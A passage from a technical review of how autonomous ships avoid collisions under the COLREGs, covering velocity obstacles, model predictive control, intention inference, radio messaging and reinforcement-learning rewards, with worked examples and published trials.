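The planner draws a circle with a radius of 1,000 m around the other vessel. Seen from the own ship, the circle fills a cone that reaches 13.6 degrees (arcsin(1000 / 4243)) to either side of the line between the ships. If the own ship's velocity relative to the other vessel points into this cone, the two will pass within 1,000 m. Shifting the cone by the other vessel's velocity, 10 m/s to the west, gives a cone that contains the own ship's actual velocities that lead to such a pass. At 10 m/s, every course within 27 degrees of north lies inside the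 shifted cone. If the ship stays on its northerly course, it can leave the cone by slowing to about 6 m/s or speeding up to more than 16 m/s.

Kufoalor, Brekke and Johansen (2018) prove in *Proactive Collision Avoidance for ASVs using A Dynamic Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles Method* that a velocity on the edge of the cone gives a CPA equal to the minimum distance. The velocity obstacle therefore uses the same calculation as the CPA, but applies it to every possible velocity at once.

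The velocities outside the cone fall into three regions, in which the own ship passes with the other vessel to starboard, passes with it to port, or moves apart from it. Kuwata and colleagues encode the rules by deleting the starboard-side region whenever the own ship is overtaking, meets another vessel head-on or has one crossing from the right. In the worked encounter, this removes speeding up to pass ahead and every port turn that would have cleared the cone. The remaining options, slowing down or turning to starboard by 27 degrees or more, comply with Rule 15.

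Kuwata and colleagues widen the cone by the largest error they expect in the other vessel's velocity. If that error is 1 m/s in any direction, the smallest safe turn in the worked encounter grows from 27 to about 34 degrees. The cone is calculated as if a ship could change velocity instantly. A heavy ship may come too close while it is still turning, so Kufoalor and colleagues simulate the turn and discard any velocity the ship cannot reach safely.

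Kuwata and colleagues tested their autonomous boat on the water at 5 to 12 knots against an 11-metre boat with a human driver. The autonomous boat gave way to traffic from the right and turned right in most head-on meetings. In one, it passed on the left because its destination lay that way and the boats were still far apart. When a boat from the left failed to give way, the autonomous boat made an emergency manoeuvre at close range. The tracker could not estimate the heading of very slow boats reliably, so the software applied no steering rules to them. A later journal article by Kuwata reports experiments with up to four vessels, probably the first such manoeuvres on water without communication between the boats.

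The method handles the stand-on vessel least well. For a vessel crossing from the left, Kuwata and colleagues delete no region but keep the cone, so that the boat can still avoid a collision. If the cone applied from the start, the westbound vessel in the worked encounter would have to leave its course at once, against Rule 17, and could turn to port just as the own ship turned to starboard. The designer has to decide when the cone starts to apply to a stand-on vessel, which is the old question of when the give-way vessel's failure to keep clear "becomes apparent".

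### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) simulates possible actions over a time window, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. The simulation can include the ship's inertia, its rudder, the wind and the current. In *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (2016), Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez limited the search to 52 behaviours, which combine 13 course offsets (up to 90 degrees either way in steps of 15) with four engine settings (normal power, slow ahead, stop and full reverse). The computer simulates all 52 about every five seconds and picks the one with the lowest hazard. Because it tries every option, it can't get stuck on one that is only better than similar options, a common problem in MPC. Allowing one change of behaviour within the window would raise the number of options to 2,704.

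The hazard of a behaviour is

H = max (C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

where the maximum runs over all other vessels, all moments in the window and all the scenarios simulated. The terms are:

- R, the collision risk: (1 / t) × (d_safe / d)⁴ if the predicted distance d is within the safe distance d_safe, and otherwise zero, where t is the time until that moment;
- C, the cost of a collision, which grows with the square of the relative speed;
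- μ, which is 1 if the behaviour breaks Rule 14 or 15 at that moment and otherwise 0, with κ as the price of a breach;
- f, which charges for slowing down, for leaving the planned course and for changing the previous decision, and charges more for port turns than for starboard ones;
- g, a penalty for running aground.

Halving the distance multiplies R by sixteen, and a danger one minute away counts five times as much as the same danger five minutes away.

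Suppose d_safe is 1,000 m in the worked encounter, and the ship turns at once. With a 15-degree turn, it passes the other vessel at about 550 m, which carries some collision risk. With a 30-degree turn to either side, it passes at 1,100 m, so R is zero and the rules must determine which way to turn. But Johansen and colleagues count a crossing only while the two courses differ by more than 68.5 degrees. The port turn reduces the difference from 90 to 60 degrees, so μ is zero and the planner registers no breach. Only the larger penalty for port turns in f then keeps the own ship from crossing the other vessel's bow. A planner that stored the type of encounter, as Bergman and Ljungqvist's does, could avoid missing the breach.

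Because the planner penalises breaches instead of banning them, the ship breaks a rule if every lawful option is dangerous enough, much as Rule 2(b) allows. The size of the penalty is a guess, and Johansen and colleagues' paper does not cover the ethical and legal side of such tuning. In their simulated head-on meeting, the ship turned to starboard and later returned to its route, though its commands switched back and forth while the other vessel moved along the edge of the safety circle.

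Several groups have since tested MPC outside simulation. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) describes full-scale trials in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway. The boat tracked one real vessel by radar, without any communication, and avoided both that vessel and simulated obstacles. The algorithm complies with Rules 8, 13 and 17 but only favours manoeuvres that follow Rules 14 and 15. In other full-scale experiments, Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues (2019) had to handle false radar tracks and tracks that disappeared. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports trials in the North Sea, in a challenge that the research institute Deltares set as part of a Dutch initiative with the coastguard and navy. For confined water, *COLREGs-compliant model predictive collision avoidance for autonomous ships in restricted environments* reports successful overtaking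 and meeting manoeuvres in a towing tank.

### Interval programming

A ship usually has several aims at once, such as reaching its destination, keeping clear of one vessel and giving way to another. A simple program that averages the best course for each aim can go wrong. If the best course is 40 degrees to port for one aim and 40 degrees to starboard for another, the average is straight ahead.

Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues (2006), in *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft*, have each aim score every option instead. An option is a heading, a speed and a time for which to hold them. Interval programming then finds the option with the highest weighted sum,

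w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where each f is the score from one aim and each w its weight. Suppose the route scores 100 for holding course and 80 for a 30-degree turn either way, and the crossing rule, with twice the weight, scores 0 for holding course, 100 for the starboard turn and 30 for the port turn. The totals are 100, 280 and 140, so the ship turns to starboard. The method approximates each score by linear pieces, about 600 of them for the route, and searches through combinations of pieces. In 2006 a 600 MHz computer could do this four times a second.

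Benjamin and colleagues tested the method with two autonomous kayaks that exchanged positions by radio. One kayak followed the rules and the other did not try to avoid a collision. In the head-on test, the first kayak turned to starboard. In the crossing test, it slowed down and let the other pass, because its route aim penalised detours but not delay. Benjamin and colleagues say that these results do not justify calling the system compliant with the COLREGs. Woerner's *COLREGS-Compliant Autonomous Collision Avoidance Using Multi-Objective Optimization with Interval Programming* (2014) extended the approach to crowded water, such as a harbour, where vehicles with separate missions share the space.

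### What the planner assumes about the other vessel

All these methods need a forecast of the other vessel's movement, and for an unfamiliar vessel the forecast rests on an assumption.

The simplest assumption is that the other vessel will keep its velocity. This makes planning very fast, because one check in velocity space covers all future moments. *VORRT-COLREGs* (Dubey and Louis, 2021) uses it to test each step of a long path grown from random points, and computes a new path when the old one stops being safe. Frequent replanning makes the assumption tolerable as long as the other vessel changes course slowly. It works worst when other vessels alter course to cooperate. Kufoalor and colleagues simulated a boat among three others, using plain velocity obstacles. When the others held their courses, the boat kept the required 185 m. When they altered course to cooperate, the planner treated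 the start of a turn as a lasting new course, and the boat came too close and had to swerve.

A planner can assume that the other vessel obeys the rules. This lets a stand-on vessel hold its course and lets a ship choose which way to turn in a head-on meeting. In one of Kuwata and colleagues' trials, the oncoming boat went straight on. A left turn would have scored better on the autonomous boat's cost function, but it turned right because a driver following Rule 14 would also have turned right. An unfamiliar vessel may ignore the rules, or it may follow them in an unexpected way, for example by slowing down where the planner expects a steady speed. Johansen and colleagues suggest simulating extra scenarios, such as a starboard turn by the other vessel, but the planner doesn't know when that turn would come. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (2019)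 adds a short-range layer for emergencies. The combined system avoided collision in all three simulated scenarios, which included vessels that ignored the rules.

Reciprocal methods assume that the other vessel runs the same algorithm and does its share of the avoiding. The best-known, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), came out of research on robots and simulated crowds. Each agent finds the smallest change in relative velocity that leaves the cone, and makes half of it. This keeps identical agents from overcorrecting back and forth. In the worked encounter the required change is 3.3 m/s, so the own ship makes 1.7 m/s of it by turning 6 degrees to starboard and slowing to 8.6 m/s. If the other vessel does its half, they pass at 1,000 m, but if it holds its course, as Rule 17 requires, they pass at about 500 m. The own ship would then make half of the remaining change on each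 later cycle, which is the kind of series of small alterations that Rule 8 warns against.

Kufoalor and colleagues think vessels at sea hardly ever share the effort of avoiding a collision exactly equally, and their planner varies its share. When a vessel crosses from starboard, the planner takes on up to half of the avoidance beyond 1,000 m and up to all of it inside that range. The amount depends on whether the other vessel seems to be cooperating, which is a simple way of inferring its intentions. In simulation, this avoided the problems that a planner based on plain velocity obstacles had. The ranges suit boats travelling at 5 m/s, but the ships in the worked encounter would cover the last 1,000 m in 71 seconds, which is late for a give-way vessel to act.

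A single planner that directs every ship does not depend on predictions of what other ships will do. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Thakar, Agrawal and PB, 2023) describes a program that first computes the shortest path for each vessel on a grid. It then finds the first moment at which two vessels would occupy the same cell, reroutes the pair according to the rules, and repeats the search until no conflict remains. It worked for ten simulated vessels, and for two real ones on a lake in Bhopal, India. But the program needs the destination of every vessel, and every vessel must follow the path it is given. An unfamiliar vessel does not supply its destination or follow an assigned path, and one such ship can disrupt the plans of all the others because each path depends on the rest.

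The most cautious assumption is that the other vessel may do anything physically possible. A manoeuvre that is safe on this assumption is safe whatever software the other vessel runs, but few manoeuvres qualify. Suppose the other vessel in the worked encounter could head off in any direction at 10 m/s. If the own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard to comply with Rule 15, after 220 seconds it enters water that the other vessel could have reached by then. If it turns 30 degrees to port, it stays out of such water for 820 seconds. A planner that required a manoeuvre to be guaranteed safe for five minutes would reject the lawful turn and accept the one across the other vessel's bow. Real ships can't change direction instantly, so the reachable area is smaller than this. Set-based prediction, a method used in formal proofs, computes it properly.

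### What published planners leave out

Choosing the manoeuvre is only a small part of what a navigator does. *COLREG and MASS* (Chang, Wijeratne and colleagues, 2024), a review, divides collision avoidance into 53 tasks, grouped into eight steps: situation awareness, detecting other vessels, finding the dangerous ones, determining the situation and rule, judging the available sea-room, selecting an action, carrying it out and monitoring it. On today's ships, detection is fully automated, people alone select the action, and the other six steps involve both people and automation.

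Chang and colleagues checked 32 papers from 2018 to mid-2022 against this list. More than 60 per cent of the papers dealt with selecting the manoeuvre, but only one worked out how much sea-room the ships would have. None dealt with five inputs that still need a person: the ship's own status, information from traffic services on shore, chart updates, notices to mariners and sailing directions. These gaps affect how a planner applies the rules. A ship that is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre has different duties under Rule 18, and a planner that never receives a notice about a new wreck may turn the ship to starboard on to the wreck.

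The review also found only one paper with even a preliminary real-life test, but its sample left out the Trondheimsfjord and North Sea trials and the earlier American ones, so it undercounts the testing that has been done. Its finding that inputs were missing is stronger evidence, since none of the trials described above supplied them either.

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a planner that fills the gap on sea-room. It replaces each velocity cone with a straight boundary along one of the cone's edges, chosen according to the rules, then picks the allowed velocity closest to the planned one. To keep the ship off shoals, a separate program covers each shallow area with as few circles as it can without closing off too much deep water. The planner treats these circles as stationary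 obstacles.

In simulation, the own ship made a 7,000-metre passage at 10 m/s past shoals and stayed at least 552 m from a vessel approaching head-on. In a second run, with one vessel head-on and another crossing from starboard, it stayed at least 597 m from both. The detours added about 800 m to the route, and each decision took less than 6 milliseconds. However, for two sample shoals, the circles covered about 30 per cent more area than the shoals themselves, or about 24 per cent more with a finer grid. In a narrow channel, that excess could block water that is deep enough for the ship.

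If no velocity satisfies all the constraints, the planner orders the ship to stop. In the worked encounter, an instant stop would let the other vessel pass 3,000 m ahead. But a loaded tanker takes a long time to stop, and once it has lost its speed it cannot steer clear if the other vessel turns towards it.

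## How can a ship find out what an unfamiliar vessel intends?

A planner that assumes the other vessel will hold its course, obey the rules or do half of the avoiding goes wrong when that vessel does something else. A ship can instead estimate the other vessel's intentions by watching how it moves or by communicating with it. Watching works on any vessel the sensors can track, while communication requires the other vessel to take part but can reveal a turn before it starts.

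### Updating a belief from motion

Take the worked encounter from the bridge of the westbound vessel. It must hold its course at first, and Rule 17 lets it act once it "becomes apparent" that the northbound vessel is not giving way. Suppose its software considers three hypotheses. The northbound vessel will give way, or it will hold its course on purpose, or nobody on board has noticed the westbound vessel. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis H after an observation E:

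P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E | H) is the chance of seeing E if H is true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One minute has passed, four minutes remain, and the northbound vessel has not turned. The numbers here are illustrative. We assume that 30 per cent of ships that eventually give way would still be on their old course at this point.

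| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no turn yet | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will give way | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Holds course on purpose | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Has not noticed | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If only one in ten of the remaining give-way ships would wait until 150 seconds before the collision, a second update at that point cuts the probability that the other vessel will give way to 21 per cent. A designer could let the westbound vessel act when this probability drops below, say, 50 per cent, which would give a numerical meaning to "becomes apparent". The result depends heavily on the starting belief. A program that began at 99 per cent would still be at 75 per cent and would keep waiting.

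The odds between the other two hypotheses stay at three to two while the northbound vessel sails straight on, because both predict the same track. A signal may separate them, because an officer who had not noticed the westbound vessel might turn on hearing it, while one who was holding course on purpose probably would not. Under Rule 34, a vessel that doubts whether another is doing enough to avoid a collision must sound at least five short, rapid blasts on its whistle. At 150 seconds the ships are about 2,100 m apart, which is within the nominal whistle range of ships 75 m or longer.

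### Why a ship might behave as it does

Du, Goerlandt and colleagues (2020), in *Improving stand-on ship's situational awareness*, estimated the give-way ship's intention for the stand-on ship, which has to wait for the other to act. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) went further with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked variables whose probabilities the software updates as the encounter unfolds. The variables include how early the other ship thinks it should act, what distance it regards as safe, which rule it thinks applies and whether it means to comply. The network can therefore represent two ships that disagree about whether they are overtaking or crossing. Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction* that most earlier maritime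 methods could not do this, because they relied on the own ship's reading of the encounter to interpret the other vessel's behaviour.

Mahipala's group added shallow water and the other vessel's next waypoint to the network. At each step the software enters what it can measure, such as the distance and time to the closest point of approach and any change of course since the encounter began. It then assumes that the ship's behaviour fits its intentions and calculates which intentions would make that true. Another variable represents a ship behaving in a way the model does not describe. Its probability starts at 1 per cent and rises when nothing else explains the track. The software then scores possible future tracks by how well they fit the inferred intentions.

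The starting probabilities came from 1,377 encounters in Norwegian AIS records from 2018 to 2021. The figure for ample time looks doubtful because Mahipala and colleagues measured it from the start of each recorded encounter to the closest point, an average of about 42 minutes. That interval depends on where the record begins, and the officer may have acted much later. Only about 1 per cent of the resulting distribution lies below five minutes, so in the worked encounter the network would classify a northbound vessel still on its course as already late. Mahipala and colleagues say that their distributions are specific to this dataset, and that a safe distance probably depends on a ship's size, speed and type.

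The researchers replayed three encounters from the same records. In one, two ships met head-on and the ship under study turned to port, towards its next waypoint, instead of to starboard as Rule 14 requires. Within three minutes the network had ruled out a collision-avoidance manoeuvre and favoured the tracks that led to the waypoint. In a narrower passage it gave no weight to two tracks that ran too close to the shore. These are good predictions, but the researchers had taken the waypoints from the recorded voyages. In a live encounter, a ship would need the other vessel to send its route.

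In *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (2023), Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues ran the original network on historical encounters. They used records of how early ships act and how close they come to flag unusual behaviour. *Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (2020) fed inferred intentions into a model predictive controller, and Tengesdal and others tested that combination in full-scale experiments in confined waters in 2024. For inland ships, Tran, Johansen and Negenborn predict a nearby ship's intention from the type of situation in *A collision avoidance algorithm with intention prediction for inland waterways ships*.

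### Acting to reduce the doubt

A ship that only watches an unfamiliar vessel may learn its intentions too late. Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024), in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance*, had a boat choose manoeuvres partly by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the other vessel's intentions. They predicted only the side on which the other vessel would pass, because predictions of a ship's exact track can be wrong by hundreds of metres.

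The line from a ship to another vessel turns anticlockwise if the other vessel will pass on the left and clockwise if it will pass on the right. On a collision course the line does not turn, which is the compass test in Rule 7. Jeong and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each side from the last ten seconds of the other vessel's movement, using a month of AIS records and some synthetic encounters. It reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. The records included any two ships due to pass within 3 nautical miles of each other, so many of the cases were probably easy.

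The planner measures doubt as entropy. If p is the probability that the other vessel will pass on the left, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The planner measures its uncertainty about the other vessel's intention as entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. For each course and speed that the boat could take, the planner draws 1,000 noisy versions of the other vessel's position and velocity and calculates how much entropy would remain. The reduction in entropy is the information gain, which the planner weighs against the length of the detour and the closest point of approach (CPA). It excludes any action that would enter a forbidden zone around another vessel.

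In the worked encounter, sensor noise makes passing on either side look about equally likely while the own ship steers north. A 5-degree turn to starboard moves the bearing by only 0.7 degrees in the first minute and leaves much of the doubt. A 30-degree turn moves it by 4.7 degrees and nearly settles which side it will be. The larger turn reveals little about what the officer on the other bridge intends, but it changes the geometry so that the officer's plans matter less. Rule 8 likewise calls for a large, obvious change of course.

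The method works poorly for the stand-on vessel. Jeong and colleagues illustrate it with a stand-on boat that turns early because the other vessel might cross its bow, and they call this good seamanship. Rule 17 does not permit the turn at that stage, and the turn could cancel out one that the give-way vessel is just starting.

Jeong and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with 10, 20 or 30 other vessels in a square 200 m across. In some scenes every other vessel held its velocity. In the rest, a fifth of them avoided collisions, each using a planner drawn at random from four published types. The boat did not assume that any of them used its own algorithm. It reached its goal without contact or a near miss in 95.9 per cent of runs. The same planner without the information term or the neural network succeeded in 92.6 per cent, and a velocity obstacle planner in 66.8 per cent. When only physical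 contact counted as failure, every method succeeded in more than 97 per cent of runs. The gain from reducing doubt was therefore small and came from keeping a proper distance.

Scenes with cooperative vessels were not always safer than scenes without them. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the cooperative vessels also reacted to one another and got in each other's way.

At sea off Barbados, their 2.5-metre boat made three circuits among four virtual vessels without a near miss, while the velocity obstacle planner had 29. The virtual vessels followed fixed loops, so the trial could not test whether a crew would misread the boat. The researchers also replayed a 2015 collision off Cape Kodomari in Japan, in which a 225-metre ship failed to give way to a 12.6-metre vessel whose crew thought it would pass ahead. With their planner in control, the small vessel got clear. It also got clear, by a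 slightly smaller margin, when they replaced the neural network's predictions with random ones, so the avoidance rules were mostly responsible in that case.

Jeong and colleagues suggested, as a next step, that the planner account for how the other vessel responds to the own ship's actions. Mahipala, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, have since extended a scheme for coordinating crewless ships to include crewed ships, which lack the computers to take part. They use a dynamic Bayesian network in place of the crewed ship's replies, and have tested this only in simulation.

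### Planning for both vessels at once

Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, built interaction into the planner itself. Their method is a form of model predictive control that works by sampling. The computer draws 1,000 or 2,000 random sequences of thruster commands, simulates each one ten seconds ahead and gives it a cost S. It then averages the sequences, with weights proportional to

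w = exp(−(S − S_min) / λ)

where S_min is the lowest cost found and λ sets how strongly the cheapest sequences dominate. The boat carries out the first command of the average and starts again.

Each boat draws sequences for itself and the other vessels. It scores them on every vessel's progress towards its goal, on collisions, and on whether any vessel breaks the rules to turn right in a head-on meeting and to give way to traffic from the right. In the simulations the penalty was 100 for a breach and 2,000 for a collision, so a boat would break a rule to avoid a crash. The boat carries out only its own part of the resulting joint plan. It doesn't know where the other vessels are going, so it projects each one's present velocity ten seconds ahead and takes the end point as that vessel's goal.

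None of the 780 simulated runs on maps of real Amsterdam canals ended in a collision or a deadlock, and there were three rule breaches in total. In 260 runs, a single computer steered all the vessels. In another 260, each vessel planned for itself but received the others' goals. Only the last 260 resemble a meeting with an unfamiliar vessel, because each vessel had to estimate the others' goals. With four vessels in the narrow Herengracht, estimating goals raised the average time to finish from about 45 to 56 seconds.

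In all 780 runs, however, every vessel used the same planner. Trevisan and colleagues explicitly assume that each vessel has the others' exact positions and velocities, and that all vessels minimise the same cost function and handle alike. The boats in the field trials also shared a planner. Two identical boats, 90 cm long and travelling at up to 0.3 m/s, met ten times head-on and ten times crossing on a lake at Delft, with no collisions or rule breaches. Each planned ten times a second on its own computer. Instead of using sensors, they sent each other their positions and velocities over WiFi, but not their goals or plans. In one head-on meeting, each boat planned to do half of the avoiding and correctly predicted that the other would do the same, because both were running the same program.

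Running identical software on every vessel is not enough. Trevisan and colleagues also tested a version in which each vessel treated the others as moving at constant velocity. Even with all the vessels running it, this version failed in 8 of 100 head-on meetings, 2 of 100 crossings and 18 of 60 runs with four vessels. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both vessels turned left. The joint planner succeeded because each vessel's model of the others was right, which nobody can guarantee for an unfamiliar vessel. The only evidence on such encounters comes from the group's earlier work, in which a boat using the planner met a human-piloted vessel that ignored the rules. The boat stopped and went on once the other vessel had passed, a response that suits a 15-kilogram boat better than a large ship.

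### Voice radio

Under Rule 34, a power-driven vessel in sight of another sounds one short blast when it alters course to starboard, two for port and three when its engines are running astern. These signals describe a manoeuvre that has begun. Officers can discuss a manoeuvre in advance over VHF radio, which every merchant ship has on its bridge, but accident investigators have repeatedly found that officers misunderstood each other.

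*MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's guidance on radio and AIS, describes collisions that followed agreements made by radio. In a case published in 2002, a ship in fog called for a "red to red" passing, port side to port side. The other ship agreed, but the caller had meant "green to green", starboard side to starboard side, and they collided. In a case from 2006, an officer agreed a starboard-to-starboard passing with someone on the wrong ship. The agreement required a turn that the rules forbade. Had the officer agreed to a manoeuvre that complied with the rules, the ships would have passed clear despite the mistaken identity. In 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea, with hardly any other traffic, after their officers had negotiated a manoeuvre contrary to the rules.

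*Use of VHF in collision avoidance* (2018), by the ship insurer Steamship Mutual, draws the same lesson from the 2017 collision of the *Huayang Endeavour* and the *Seafrontier* in the Dover Strait. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme, adds that habitually calling other vessels by VHF weakens officers' confidence in the rules, and that if a give-way vessel does nothing, the stand-on vessel should act instead of calling.

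There is also evidence in favour of using VHF radio. In October 2023 the cargo ship *Verity*, which had to keep clear of the bulk carrier *Polesie*, collided with it in the German Bight and sank, and five of *Verity*'s seven crew died. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) concluded that early use of VHF could have avoided ambiguity about what each ship was doing. The traffic service for the area used a channel on which ships could hear the service but not each other.

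The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In the bad cases, officers replaced the rules with a private agreement by radio, and one misheard word was enough to cause a collision. An early call that says "I am giving way under the rules and will pass behind you" is much less dangerous if misheard, because the listener should already expect that manoeuvre.

### Routes, data links and identity signals

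Digital messages avoid the problems of accent and language, and they can carry the sender's identity. Leavitt (2017), in a thesis at MIT, had autonomous vessels transmit either their intended manoeuvre or their projected positions, and tested both in simulation and on the water. Jeong and colleagues object that all his vessels behaved alike, and that knowing the others' intentions allowed a vessel to relax the rules. Relaxing the rules is risky with unfamiliar vessels, for the same reason that radio agreements are. Some protocols go further and have ships exchange proposed manoeuvres until no ship would gain by changing its own.

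Exchanging planned routes is a more modest option. A route shows where a ship will turn to follow its own voyage plan, which a radar track cannot show until the turn begins. *Polesie* was heading 273 degrees and planned to turn to 256 degrees at its next waypoint, which was 44 minutes away at about 04:10. The collision came at 04:55. A shared route would have shown *Verity*'s officer that a 17-degree turn to port was due at about the time the ships would meet. It might not have saved *Verity*, because MAIB found that both watchkeepers were willing to pass far too close. A planned route also leaves out any turn a ship makes to avoid another vessel, so the ship has to send an update when it departs from the plan.

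From 2028, ships may carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of AIS. This newer radio system keeps the AIS broadcast and adds two-way channels for longer messages, which could include a ship's route or next manoeuvre. ABS's *Brief* (2026), a ship classification society's summary of IMO's May 2026 meeting, describes VDES as a permitted alternative. The change doesn't require any ship to broadcast its route or next manoeuvre.

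An autonomous ship could also signal that it is autonomous, for example with the special light that most officers in Hannaford and colleagues' survey favoured. An officer would learn little from the light alone, since two autonomous ships may run quite different software. The light would be more informative if data on when such ships act were published. Suppose the northbound vessel in the worked encounter carried the light, and its type was known to turn at least 240 seconds before a collision in 99 per cent of the cases in which it gives way. If it had not turned by then, the estimated chance that it would give way would drop from 90 to 8 per cent in a single update, compared with a drop to 73 per cent for an ordinary ship. The westbound vessel could then act a minute and a half sooner.

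### Can a ship rely on a message?

A ship cannot always rely on messages, because the other vessel sometimes sends none, misunderstands one, or does not do what it said it would. Many small craft need not carry AIS, and MGN 324 warns that warships may lack it too, that a master may switch it off, and that its data can be faulty. In the 2002 collision, two trained crews misunderstood a message. A vessel may also state its intentions in good faith and then act differently because its plans change or it meets a third ship.

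A false message can be worse than no message. In the earlier example, the westbound vessel might receive a message 240 seconds before the collision that the northbound vessel "will keep clear". If ships that will give way send this message 80 per cent of the time and other ships send it 10 per cent of the time, the probability that the northbound vessel will give way rises from 73 to 96 per cent. If it still has not turned 150 seconds before the collision, the probability is 68 per cent, compared with 21 per cent without the message, so the westbound vessel keeps waiting.

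A more exact message does less harm. If the message had been "I will turn 30 degrees to starboard within one minute", a missing turn would be much stronger evidence that the ship did not mean it. If only one in a hundred ships that mean it would turn that late, the probability at 150 seconds is 18 per cent, and the westbound vessel stops waiting about as soon as it would have without any message. Messages should therefore state a manoeuvre and a time that the receiver can check by radar.

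A stricter design could let a message make the ship act sooner but never later. This protects the ship against any message that proves false, but it gives up the main benefit of communication, which is to stop a stand-on vessel from turning out of caution just as the give-way vessel turns. The choice depends on how often vessels fail to do what their messages said, and nobody will know that until many of them are sending such messages. If a yacht sends nothing, the ship can judge its intentions only from its track.

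## Can a ship learn to follow the rules by reinforcement learning?

The planners described so far rely on thresholds and forecasts written by engineers. Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces much of this with trial and error. A program steers a simulated ship, receives a score after every step, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total. Engineers still decide what earns points and how the other simulated vessels move, and both decisions affect whether the ship will follow the collision regulations.

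### The training loop

Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated supply ship, modelled on a laboratory replica 1.26 metres long. (This Norwegian group is not the Meyers team that tested a boat on the Charles River.)

At each step, the controller receives 33 numbers. Six describe the ship's own motion and its position relative to the planned route. The other 27 come from 180 simulated range-finding beams with a reach of 1.5 km, which the program groups into nine sectors around the ship. For each sector, the controller receives the distance the ship could travel and the velocity of the nearest moving vessel. When the researchers fed in each beam's reading separately, training stalled.

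A neural network, called the policy, converts the observation into an action, here a forward thrust and a turning force. The simulator then moves the vessels forward one step and returns a reward. Each voyage is an episode and begins with a random layout of vessels and of circles that stand for islands.

An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the network after every 8,192 steps, gathered from eight parallel simulations. It estimates whether each action led to more reward than the policy usually earns from the same situation, and makes the better actions more likely. It also limits the size of each change, because large changes can make training unstable. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a reward 693 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

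### Writing Rules 14 and 15 into a reward

The simplest reward would be a single payment at the end of a successful voyage, but Meyer and colleagues judged this too rare a signal to learn from. Their reward arrives at every step. It is −10,000 after a collision, and otherwise

r = λ × r_path + r_avoid + r_time

The r_path term pays for speed along the planned route and for staying close to it. If it paid only for closeness, the ship would learn to reach the route and stop there. The r_time term is a constant deduction that discourages delay. The r_avoid term contains penalties for being near land and near other vessels, and the penalty for vessels is where the rules come in. For one beam that hits a vessel, it is

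P = (1 − λ) × 1 / (1 + exp |θ|) × 75 × exp((a × v − b) × x)

- x is the distance to the vessel in metres.
- θ is the vessel's angle off the bow. With θ in radians, this factor is 0.5 dead ahead and 0.04 dead astern, so danger ahead counts most.
- v is the speed at which the vessel moves towards the own ship, in m/s. It is negative if the vessel is moving away.
- a and b are constants that differ between the starboard side, the port side and the stern.
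- λ sets the balance between following the route and avoiding collision. With a vessel approaching at 300 m, the route reward keeps only 4 per cent of its value. Once the vessel is moving away at that distance, it recovers to 38 per cent, and the ship can return to its route.

The program averages these penalties over the beams. The table shows the effect of the constants by giving the part of the formula from 75 onwards for a vessel 300 m away.

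| Other vessel's motion | To starboard | To port | Astern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching at 0.2 m/s | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Approaching at 1 m/s | 30 | 41 | 30 |
| Moving away at 1 m/s | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ship earns more reward by passing behind a crossing vessel, because that vessel is soon moving away and then adds almost no penalty. Meyer and colleagues also meant to penalise vessels to starboard more heavily, since a ship that obeys Rules 14 and 15 normally ends up with the other vessel on its port side. Their constants do this only for vessels approaching at less than about 0.7 m/s. Above that speed, vessels to port are penalised more, because the researchers reduced the effect of speed on the starboard penalty to stop the ship from overreacting there.

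The constants also suit only slow traffic. If a vessel to starboard approaches faster than 1.75 m/s (3.4 knots), a × v − b becomes positive and the penalty per beam grows with distance. A designer therefore can't use such a reward unchanged on a full-sized ship.

The formula does not mention turning to starboard, but the trained ship did so in head-on meetings, and it passed behind vessels crossing from either side. When the other vessel approached at an angle of more than 45 degrees, however, the ship crossed ahead of it. The formula favours this because passing ahead moves the other vessel towards the stern, where the angle factor is small, and saves a sharp turn away from the route. The ship therefore scored well while doing what a give-way vessel must avoid under Rule 15 if circumstances allow. Meyer and colleagues point out that it passed with a good margin and that "keep well clear"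 is ambiguous, but that phrase comes from Rule 16, and Rule 15 still applies when the margin is good.

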